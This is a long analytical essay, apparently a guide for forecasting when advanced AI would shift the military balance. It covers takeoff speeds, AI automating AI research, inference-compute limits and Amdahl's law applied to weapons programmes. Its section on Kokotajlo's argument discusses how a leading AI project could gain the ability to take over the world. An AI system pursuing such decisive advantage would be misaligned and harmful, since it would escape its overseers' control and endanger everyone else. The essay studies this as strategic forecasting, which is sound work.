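Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from AGI to superintelligence. A military estimate can conveniently use the same measure, with three cases: a year or less, one to five years, and more than five years.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a camp that thinks AI will improve its own algorithms in an "intelligence explosion" lasting 3 to 12 months. Daily life might look much the same throughout, so superintelligence would arrive when shipyards and armies had barely changed.

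An older model by Tom Davidson, now at the research institute Forethought, fits the intermediate case. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, about three years would pass between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. Armed forces would get steadily better tools during those years, but the whole takeoff would take less time than the Pentagon usually needs to develop one major weapon.

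In the slow case, most of the acceleration would come from more chips and robots and would build up over 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours notes that people who expect this are often economists, while those who expect a fast takeoff tend to come from mathematics, physics, philosophy or computer science. A slow takeoff would give armed forces time to adapt, and factories might be highly automated before superintelligence arrived. The slow case must also cover AI that stops improving soon after AGI. According to gentic.news, Anthropic considers this the least likely of three futures it has outlined.

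The table shows how the lag in the missile example changes if superintelligence arrives one, three or ten years after AGI. Without help from superintelligence, the missile force takes 5.5 years, the last three of which are spent on production. The table assumes that superintelligence doubles the speed of the remaining work, which is an invented figure.

| Takeoff | When superintelligence arrives | Lag if all remaining work speeds up | Lag if everything except production speeds up |
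|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Start of 2033, halfway through development | 3.25 years | 4.75 years |
| Intermediate | Start of 2035, six months into production | 4.25 years | 5.5 years |
| Slow | Start of 2042, with the missiles already in service | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |

The third column follows a simple rule:

**new lag = time to superintelligence + (old lag − time to superintelligence) ÷ speed-up**

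The rule applies only if superintelligence arrives before the old lag ends, so whether a takeoff is fast enough to shorten the lag depends on the weapon. A ten-year takeoff would cut the submarine's lag from 18.5 years to 14.25 but would not shorten the missile's. A cyber tool with a lag of 2.25 years would be in service before a three-year takeoff had finished.

A fast takeoff could also make new weapons obsolete sooner. If engineers settle the missile's design a month before superintelligence arrives, they may soon have a much better one. A state that builds at once may therefore stockpile inferior missiles, whose software it can update later but whose engines it can't. But if it keeps waiting for the next design, it will never build anything. Fast takeoff therefore favours weapons whose performance depends mostly on software, and cheap ones that factories can make in small batches.

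### How AI could speed up its own progress

A software intelligence explosion is the main reason to expect a fast takeoff. AI systems would do AI research and find better algorithms, which would make each AI more capable and let the same chips run more copies. This larger, more capable workforce would then find the next improvements sooner, without needing a new chip factory.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. Suppose a company doubles the research effort behind its algorithms and keeps the same chips. If the algorithms become more than twice as good, the company can run the equivalent of more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. If the algorithms become only 1.5 times as good, the AI workforce grows by half, the next round adds less, and the acceleration fades unless the company adds chips.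 According to 80,000 Hours, estimates based on past research are consistent with either result, with a good chance that the algorithms would more than double in quality.

In March 2025 Davidson estimated that an intelligence explosion would most likely squeeze three years of AI progress into one, and might squeeze in as many as ten. In recent years, better algorithms have multiplied the number of AI systems a given number of chips can run by about three each year. Three years of progress at that rate would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million, all more capable than the originals.

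The most disputed limit on how fast AI improves is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test an algorithm to learn whether it works, and large tests need a lot of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the debate. Defenders of the AI 2027 scenario argue that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. They also estimate that algorithms have supplied about half of AI's progress since 2020. On that basis, if algorithms improved ten times as fast while the stock of chips stayed the same, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast. Sceptics reply that algorithms could not improve that fast without more chips for experiments.

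Diminishing returns also slow progress, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. 80,000 Hours expects gains from better algorithms to run out fairly quickly, although more chips and an industrial explosion (automated factories building more automated factories) could keep progress accelerating. But even a year of explosive progress might take AI well past human ability.

Research judgement could also hold AI back. If people still had to choose the problems and decide when to abandon an idea, they would limit the pace even if AI did everything else instantly:

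**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that AI does)**

Research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Takeoff could therefore look gradual for years and then become very fast as AI took over the last few human jobs. It could also stay gradual if those jobs were the hardest to automate.

### Evidence from 2026

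AI's share of AI research is rising quickly, at least at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If 26 per cent were a share of working time, the formula would give a speed-up of only about 1.35, but the speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near full automation by the end of that year, but that is a long way to extend a six-month trend.

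METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is stronger evidence, because METR measured what the research produced. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

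However, the estimate depends a lot on which models it includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of a broad benchmark index, but only a 1.4-fold speed-up when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

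A change in technique can also look like a feedback loop for a while. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three measures, these models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

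Progress also seems to increase less than staff output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had roughly quadrupled their output. Several months later, with better models available, METR estimated that progress had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated their gains, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would produce the same pattern.

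The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Anthropic tested how often Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks had risen by 50 percentage points to 76 per cent by May 2026, gentic.news reports. But people were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

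Picking the next step in a project already under way is different from deciding which project to start. If choosing projects remains difficult for AI, people will keep some of the most important research jobs and takeoff will probably be intermediate or slow. But the rise from 51 to 64 per cent took only five months, so a weakness seen in 2026 may be gone by the milestone.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff

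A decisive advantage might not require a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo put the chance that one could at 30 per cent or more. He used Bostrom's demanding standard, the ability to take over the world, and argued in four steps:

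1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would often have been enough to defeat everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later.
2. When progress speeds up, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion. At 10 times the old pace, 30 years of technology takes 3 years. At 100 times, it takes 0.3 years, or less than four months.
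3. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its own bomb.
4. The leading project could keep its lead for several years by hoarding its discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. Spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more effective, because they would still depend on people and institutions much like today's.

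Kokotajlo later withdrew the fourth step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he says he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies entirely on its own research, the distance between the cars grows but the lead stays at three seconds. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

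Suppose the leader is one year ahead and everyone's research then becomes ten times as fast. If neither side shares anything, the rival follows the same path a year later, and the leader keeps its one-year lead. If nearly all progress comes from shared discoveries, the leader's stock of private discoveries stays at roughly one year's worth of research at the old pace, which the rival can now do in about five weeks. To stay a full year ahead, the leader would need a stock worth ten years of research at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout such a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

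He still defends the other steps, so his argument could work for a leader whose research depended little on shared discoveries. He guesses that one company doing 30 per cent of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as technology. Christiano, who had criticised the original argument, agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", but he had doubts about smaller groups, such as companies.

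The formula for a technology gap multiplies the AI lead by one less than the research speed-up. It should use the lead expected after AI progress has accelerated, which may be much shorter than today's. Suppose a state is a year ahead now, and by the milestone AI progress is four times as fast and nearly all of it comes from shared ideas. The lead will have shrunk to about three months. If AI then makes military research ten times as fast, the gap will be 2.25 years instead of the nine years implied by today's lead.

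AI companies may share less than this example assumes. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies keep more powerful models in-house than they release to the public. If AI accelerates research mainly inside the company that owns the best model, the leader could keep more of its lead.

### Designs and fielded forces

Even a 30-year lead in weapon designs would not amount to a 30-year lead in weapons. The Gulf War and Kokotajlo's historical examples all involve forces that already existed. He imagines the Germany of 1939 sent back to fight the world of 1910, where it would arrive with its tanks built and its crews trained. If it had only blueprints for the tanks, the factories of 1910 would have to learn to build them, and the oil industry of 1910 would have to fuel them.

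Suppose one state has a six-month AI lead and military research runs 60 times as fast as before. The leader will be about 30 years ahead in designs. If both states then need four years to turn designs into forces, the leader will field its new weapons only six months before its rival:

**head start in the field = AI lead + rival's lag − leader's lag**

Whether six months is enough depends on how many weapons the leader can make in that time. A factory that makes 500 drones a month would supply 3,000 before the rival received its first. A better-prepared rival could still field its weapons first, even if it started with much worse designs.

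Kokotajlo's arithmetic applies best to software, which needs hardly any production. Even with software, a lead of a few months could disappear while operators wait for access and approval.

### Setting up the scenarios

The analyst should measure takeoff from the same milestone as the lag. If the milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, much of the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence has already happened by the time it is reached, and counting it again would make the forecast date of the military shift too late.

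Each case then needs a probability. 80,000 Hours reports that experts give the intelligence explosion argument a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, but only a 10 per cent chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than people within two years of AGI. The article's author thinks 10 per cent is too low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That survey predates the evidence from 2026, which on balance favours faster takeoffs. A reasonable starting point might be 30 per cent for fast, 40 per cent for intermediate and 30 per cent for slow. If an AI chose research problems and abandoned dead ends as well as the best human researchers do, that would justify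 moving some probability from slow to fast.

Each case also needs its own range of lags. For the missile, the ranges might look like this, with a one-in-ten chance of a lag below the low figure and the same chance of one above the high figure:

| Takeoff | Probability | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 2 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Intermediate | 40% | 3.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
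| Slow | 30% | 4 years | 5.5 years | 12 years |

All these figures are judgements. The central lags for the fast and intermediate cases lie between the two columns of the earlier table because nobody knows how far superintelligence could speed up production. The fast case still has a high figure of nine years because factories and armed forces would have had little time to prepare. Each row also needs a separate probability that the force never appears.

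The analyst should keep the rows separate instead of averaging them into a single lag of about five years. Chip supply, the state of the factories and the rival's behaviour would all differ between a six-month takeoff and a fifteen-year one, so the analyst has to state which takeoff each later estimate is based on.

The probabilities should also vary with the date of AGI. If AGI arrives before 2030, the most likely reason is that AI has automated much of AI research, which would make a fast takeoff more likely. If it arrives after 2045, automating AI research has probably proved harder than it looked in 2026. An analyst might therefore give a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

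## Checking whether there is enough computing power to use the AI

In the missile example, a state with access to AGI can put as many AI engineers on the design as the job needs. It may not be able to. Every copy of a model that is doing work occupies chips and uses electricity for as long as it runs. The computing power that runs trained models, as opposed to training them, is inference compute. A state with AGI but little inference compute would have a very capable but very small workforce:

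**AI workers running at once = available inference compute ÷ compute per worker**

More chips, more electricity and more efficient models all raise the number. Longer reasoning lowers it, because each task then occupies the chips for longer.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents AI chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, limits how many chips the industry can make, so the paper estimates the number of chips from projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. It then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent works about four times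 a full-time employee's hours, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Only a fraction of the AI agents that the world's chips could run would work for any one armed force. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The table uses two invented figures, 50 million for the number of today's best agents that the world's chips could run and 5 per cent for the Pentagon's share of American capacity.

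| Compute per AGI worker, relative to today's best agents | AI workers worldwide | In the United States | Working for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50 million | 36 million | 1.8 million |
| 10 times as much | 5 million | 3.6 million | 180,000 |
| 100 times as much | 500,000 | 360,000 | 18,000 |

Mitre asked senators to imagine the equivalent of a million elite programmers. If AGI needs no more compute than today's agents, the Pentagon could run that many with capacity to spare. If AGI needs ten times as much, the Pentagon would have to take over about 28 per cent of American computing capacity. If it needs a hundred times as much, the whole country's capacity would not be enough.

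### Why the first human-level AI may be scarce

A company can improve its AI by training a model with more compute or by letting the model reason for longer on each task. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, explains how this choice affects the number of tasks the company's chips can handle. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, and once training ends, the company can use them to run copies of the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the number of copies in the millions. But if the improvement comes from spending a hundred times as much compute on each task, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

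The cost of each task rises too. Ord thinks the first human-level systems could be more expensive than the people they might replace, so governments could see a convincing demonstration of AGI some time before AGI had much effect on the world. A forecaster who measures the lag from that demonstration has to include this delay.

The company might have to run the copies more slowly instead of running fewer of them. Ord treats the two as roughly equivalent, since the total work done each day is the same, but they could differ a lot in a war. A slow AI could still design a missile, but one that took a week to respond to an intruder would be little help in defending a network. Buying more chips might only provide more slow copies.

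Long inputs also reduce how much text a given number of chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, if it ran on all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which were about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. Output falls because the chips have to process the whole input and then fetch the stored results from memory for every token they write. A model planning a campaign would probably have to read many orders, inventories and intelligence reports, so estimates based on short conversations are likely to overstate how many AI planners a state could run.

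Extreme scarcity of computing power is far from certain. Ord's argument depends on companies using the extra reasoning mainly when customers run a model. They could also use it during training, by having a model work through problems at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers with less reasoning. Today's best models already do a lot of reasoning, and Li and Bye still expect the chips to support tens of millions of copies. But AGI might have to reason for much longer to do harder work.

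### How long a shortage would last

The supply of inference compute is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents benefit more from new chips because their speed depends heavily on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory, as well as on how fast it calculates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power would eventually grow about as fast.

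If AGI needs more compute than a state has, the time to make up the shortfall is:

**delay = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

| Compute needed, relative to what is available | Delay at 4.6-fold growth a year | Delay at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 3 years | 5 years |

The 4.6-fold figure is a better measure of the work that agents could do, but it covers only one year. The 2.5-fold figure covers a longer period but misses much of the benefit of faster memory. The two figures are reasonable endpoints for a range.

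More efficient models would shorten the delay. At the recent pace, better algorithms let the same chips run about three times as many AI systems each year. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in chips, that makes capacity grow 7.5-fold a year, so a tenfold shortfall would last about 14 months instead of 2.5 years. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from better chips, so an analyst who multiplied it by the growth in chip supply would count those chips twice.

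A state also doesn't have to wait until the shortage is over. In the missile example, access takes six months and development a year, and the whole lag is 5.5 years. Suppose that at the milestone the state has a tenth of the compute its AI engineers need, and that they work in proportion to the compute they get:

| Growth in compute | Total lag if development waits for full supply | Total lag if it starts with what there is |
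|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold a year | 6.5 years | 6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 years | 6.6 years |

So a shortage that lasts 2.5 years might delay the missile force by only a little over one year, because part of the shortage passes while the state is still getting access, and the engineers get some work done during the rest. Adding the whole shortage to the lag would overstate the delay.

The computing power available also depends on when AGI arrives. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a world that reaches AGI four years earlier has about 1/39 as much when it arrives. A fast takeoff might ease the shortage by making models more efficient, but the experiments driving the takeoff would need many of the same chips.

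### Chips and power in the two countries

Growth in one country can be much slower than growth worldwide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that between November 2026 and early 2028 the site's electrical power will roughly double, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while its computing power will rise by 74 per cent. China can build other sites, but a forecaster who applied 4.6-fold growth to China would probably overestimate the country's supply of computing power unless China could buy better chips.

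China has had some success in getting AI chips. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Electricity may be the tighter limit in the United States. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist, writes for the Modern War Institute that China has more than twice as much generating capacity as the United States and is adding it fifteen times as fast. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now rates hardware by "Agents per Megawatt", the number of AI agents the hardware can run at once per megawatt. If a country can't get more power, its AI workforce can grow only as fast as that ratio improves.

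### Competing for the chips

An armed force would have to compete with everyone else who wanted to use AGI. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year, and buyers who couldn't afford the rising prices would go without. The demand figure is very uncertain because it rests on partial data, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Demand inside AI companies seems to be rising even faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on what the researchers' usage would have cost at public prices. AGI would presumably increase civilian demand just as the military wanted more.

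A rich government could outbid most customers for chips or requisition them. Taking them from a leading AI company might slow the research that gave the country its lead, but Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top companies. That may change within a few years if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry as a whole.

Secret work is harder to move, because a government can't send submarine recordings or war plans to an ordinary commercial data centre. It needs guarded buildings, separate networks and staff with security clearances. It also has to install enough chips in those buildings before AGI arrives, or wait for them afterwards. The compute available for an end point could therefore be a small share of the national total. Some military work, such as improving a drone's battery, could still run on commercial chips.

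### Two measures of usable compute

Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking two quantities. One is *National Inference Compute*, which they define as the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or another measure of useful output, at a given quality. The definition has to include quality because the chips that Li and Bye studied could run more than ten times as many low-end agents as top-tier ones. For a military forecast, the right quality is the level set by the chosen milestone.

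*Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. A country with far more chips than its rival could still be at a disadvantage early in a crisis if it mobilizes them more slowly. Suppose, using invented rates, that within a month the United States could switch 5 per cent of its capacity to military work and China could switch half. If the United States holds 72 per cent of the world's capacity and China holds 10 per cent, the United States would then have 3.6 per cent of the world total in military use and China would have 5 per cent, despite the sevenfold American advantage in overall capacity.

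This latency belongs in the state-access stage of the model. It adds nothing to the lag if the government has signed priority contracts and built secure sites before the milestone. If officials begin negotiating only after AGI arrives, it could take up much of a short AI lead.

### Computing on the battlefield

Many weapons can't rely on a distant data centre, because an enemy can jam the link. Dotterrer stresses that ships, aircraft and forward bases need computers with different designs and power supplies, and that a model too large for them is no use there, however well it performs in a data centre. He says frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within twelve months. A small drone has tighter limits on weight, power and price than a desktop computer, so an analyst might allow a year or more between the milestone and a version that runs on board. If existing drones need new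 computers, the lag also includes the time to make and fit them.

The software that already guides drones in Ukraine is much simpler than AGI, so not every drone needs AGI on board. AGI in a data centre could write better software of that kind, and the drones' onboard computers would only have to run it.

### Data centres as targets

The more a military depends on its data centres, the more reason its enemy has to attack them. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind in AI and can either wait or try to cripple its rival's AI first. Such a state has little to gain from attacking if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but waiting could look worse than war if they arrive suddenly and would be decisive.

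Inference is easier to protect than training in one respect. Ord points out that it doesn't need huge centralised sites, so a government could spread the work over many smaller ones. But the government would then have more buildings to guard and power lines to keep working.

Losses might also be hard to replace. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war over it could cut off much of the supply to both sides. Stewart reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. At a peacetime growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a country that lost 60 per cent of its inference compute to attacks would restore it within a year, but wartime growth could be slower. For an end point such as breaking a blockade of Taiwan, the safest assumption is that each side fights with roughly the compute it has on the first day, minus whatever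 it loses.

### When compute changes the date

Compute matters most when a state needs a great many AI workers for a long time, for example to run a national research programme or watch every important network in the country. It matters much less when the state needs AI for only a few valuable tasks. Ord notes that a person can use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematical problem as on an easy one. A government could put that much extra compute into a single cyber operation or war plan.

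Suppose a human expert costs $300,000 a year and an equivalent AGI worker costs ten times that. A team of 50 AGI workers would cost $150 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of what the Pentagon spent on research, development and testing in 2025, which Pruet and colleagues put at roughly $140 billion. A million AGI workers would cost $3 trillion a year, more than 20 times that budget. If costs then fell ninefold a year, the slowest rate Epoch AI has measured, the million workers would fit within the budget after about 17 months.

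A rival that stole the model would still need the chips to run it, so theft alone would not give the rival a large AI workforce. But the rival might manage one very damaging cyberattack.

More AI workers don't always produce faster results. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a country with ten times the computing power of its rival would make discoveries decisively faster. If laboratories or factories can't keep up with the AI workers, a compute shortage may not affect the date of a shift in the military balance.

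For an end point that needs a large AI workforce, an analyst might start with a 50 per cent chance of no serious shortage of computing power at the milestone, a 35 per cent chance of a tenfold shortfall and a 15 per cent chance of a hundredfold shortfall. These figures are judgements, and the chance of a shortage should be higher if AGI arrives before 2030. For a cyber edge that a small team of AI agents could provide, the analyst can usually assume that computing power adds no delay.

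## Estimating how far AI would shorten research, testing and adoption

Present-day lags come from organisations in which people do nearly all the thinking. Advanced AI could design weapons, write their software, run simulated tests, draft doctrine, tutor recruits and handle paperwork. A 12-year average for major weapons may therefore be a poor guide to a programme that starts after AGI. This is the most serious objection to forecasting long lags, and AI has already produced some results decades ahead of trend.

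*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* gives three examples of AI speeding up research that would have surprised an analyst in 2010 or 2015. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulations, a speedup that would not have come until 2045 from faster computers alone. Weapons designers rely on similar simulations. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

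But these are all computer predictions, and nobody has made most of those materials, let alone built a missile from them. How much AI shortens a lag depends on how much of the lag is work a computer can finish by itself.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described what happens when extra processors can share only part of a job. The part they can't share soon accounts for most of the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that have to wait for human judgement. For a military programme, it looks like this:

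**new duration = waiting time + (thinking time ÷ speed-up)**

Thinking time is the time people spend on analysis, design, programming and writing. Waiting time is the time taken by steps that cleverer staff could not speed up, such as physical tests, budget votes, military exercises and building trust.

Suppose a programme takes eight years, three of them thinking. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the programme takes 5 + 0.3 = 5.3 years. With infinitely fast AI it still takes five. Anyone arguing about whether superintelligence would think ten times or ten thousand times as fast as people is arguing about less than four months of this programme. The split between thinking and waiting matters far more:

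| Thinking time in an eight-year programme | AI thinks ten times as fast | AI thinks infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.3 years | 5 years |
| 6 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 7.5 years | 1.25 years | 0.5 years |

Amdahl's law is easy to misuse. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, calculates that if a stage that takes a fifth of the total time becomes twenty times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. It also warns that real workflows are not serial, and that AI may speed up checking and debugging as well.

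AI could also cut waiting time by making each attempt more likely to succeed. In the earlier missile example, half of all two-year attempts failed, so development and testing took four years on average. If AI produced designs that passed 80 per cent of the time, the average would fall to 2.5 years, even if each attempt still took two years.

There is some evidence that AI can reduce the number of tests a project needs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten. Biologists can test many proteins at once, so this may save them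 more money than time. A similar improvement could save years in a missile programme that flies only a few tests a year.

### Thinking and waiting in each stage

| Stage | Thinking that AI could speed up | Waiting that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| State access | Drafting contracts, checking security, preparing paperwork | Negotiations, decisions about secret data, installing secure computers |
| Building a military application | Design, programming, simulation | Making and measuring prototypes |
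| Testing and approval | Planning tests, analysing results, looking for faults in simulation | Flight tests, sea trials, legal decisions, votes on money |
| Training, doctrine and integration | Drafting doctrine, simulating battles, tutoring | Exercises, practice, commanders' trust |
| Fielding | Planning shipments and maintenance | Moving people, equipment and ammunition |

AI may shorten delays in state access the least, because many of them come from disagreement. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude, and faster legal work would not have settled the dispute. AI may also do little to speed up funding. It could write a budget request in an afternoon, but the Pentagon normally starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and Congress still has to vote.

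Development should speed up most, at least when a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 scientific models run about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Anyone can check such work by running the programs again. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a team of half a dozen specialists might spend about a million dollars to produce one promising new idea for breaking codes, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of those ideas may be worthless, but this hardly matters because testing them costs so little.

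Physical tests are harder to speed up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) found reports of tenfold improvements, but they often came from a single sub-task or an unusually favourable set-up. Robots can handle samples faster, but the cells still need time to grow. Weapons testing has similar limits. A navy that wants to know how a sensor performs in winter seas has to wait for winter or rely on a simulation, whose accuracy is limited by the measurements used to build it.

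AI could slow approval at first. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that software may become so easy to produce that scientists treat it as disposable, which would disrupt institutions' release reviews. If engineers submit ten times as many programs and reviewers work at the same pace, the queue grows. Letting AI do the reviews would fix this, but someone would first have to decide to trust it.

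Doctrine has the same difficulty, because officers have to read what AI writes and then practise it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a small study of three research teams, AI produced material faster than people could judge it. Of 33 logged exchanges with AI, the teams accepted one output and recorded no decision on 27. The teams were short of time, and better AI would presumably produce drafts that need less checking. But a headquarters that received fifty new battle plans a day would still have to choose one and rehearse it.

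### The undersea-sensing illustration

The submarine example from Pruet and colleagues, in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast from 2030, is an illustration, not a forecast.

Superconducting sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they have to be kept very cold. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make them more practical at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for one, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

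By Amdahl's law, the tenfold speed-up is possible for a whole field only if at least 90 per cent of its research time goes on work that AI could speed up. If 40 per cent of the time goes on making sensors and trying them at sea, and AI could not shorten that work, even infinitely fast AI would make the field only 2.5 times as fast. By 2040 it would have made 25 years of progress instead of a hundred, and reached the level otherwise expected in 2055. A navy that plans to use its submarines until late in the century should still worry about that, but it would have more time to respond.

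The example also compares fast science with slow shipbuilding, but the attacker has slow stages too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes defence programmes and science as running on two clocks, and argues that AI will put them out of step. That is a serious problem for the submarines' owner, but a rival that discovers a better sensor in 2036 still has to build and install it before it can track anything.

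### What has happened in science so far

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If the same work used to take them 40 hours, they now do it about 1.2 times as fast.

About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it verifying what AI had produced.

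This is what Amdahl's law predicts, but it's weaker evidence for long lags than it looks. The survey recruited scientists from online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. A longer list of ideas could also let a laboratory pick better ones and make more discoveries with the same number of experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not examine the quality of the ideas. Everyone in the survey was also using AI that falls well short of AGI.

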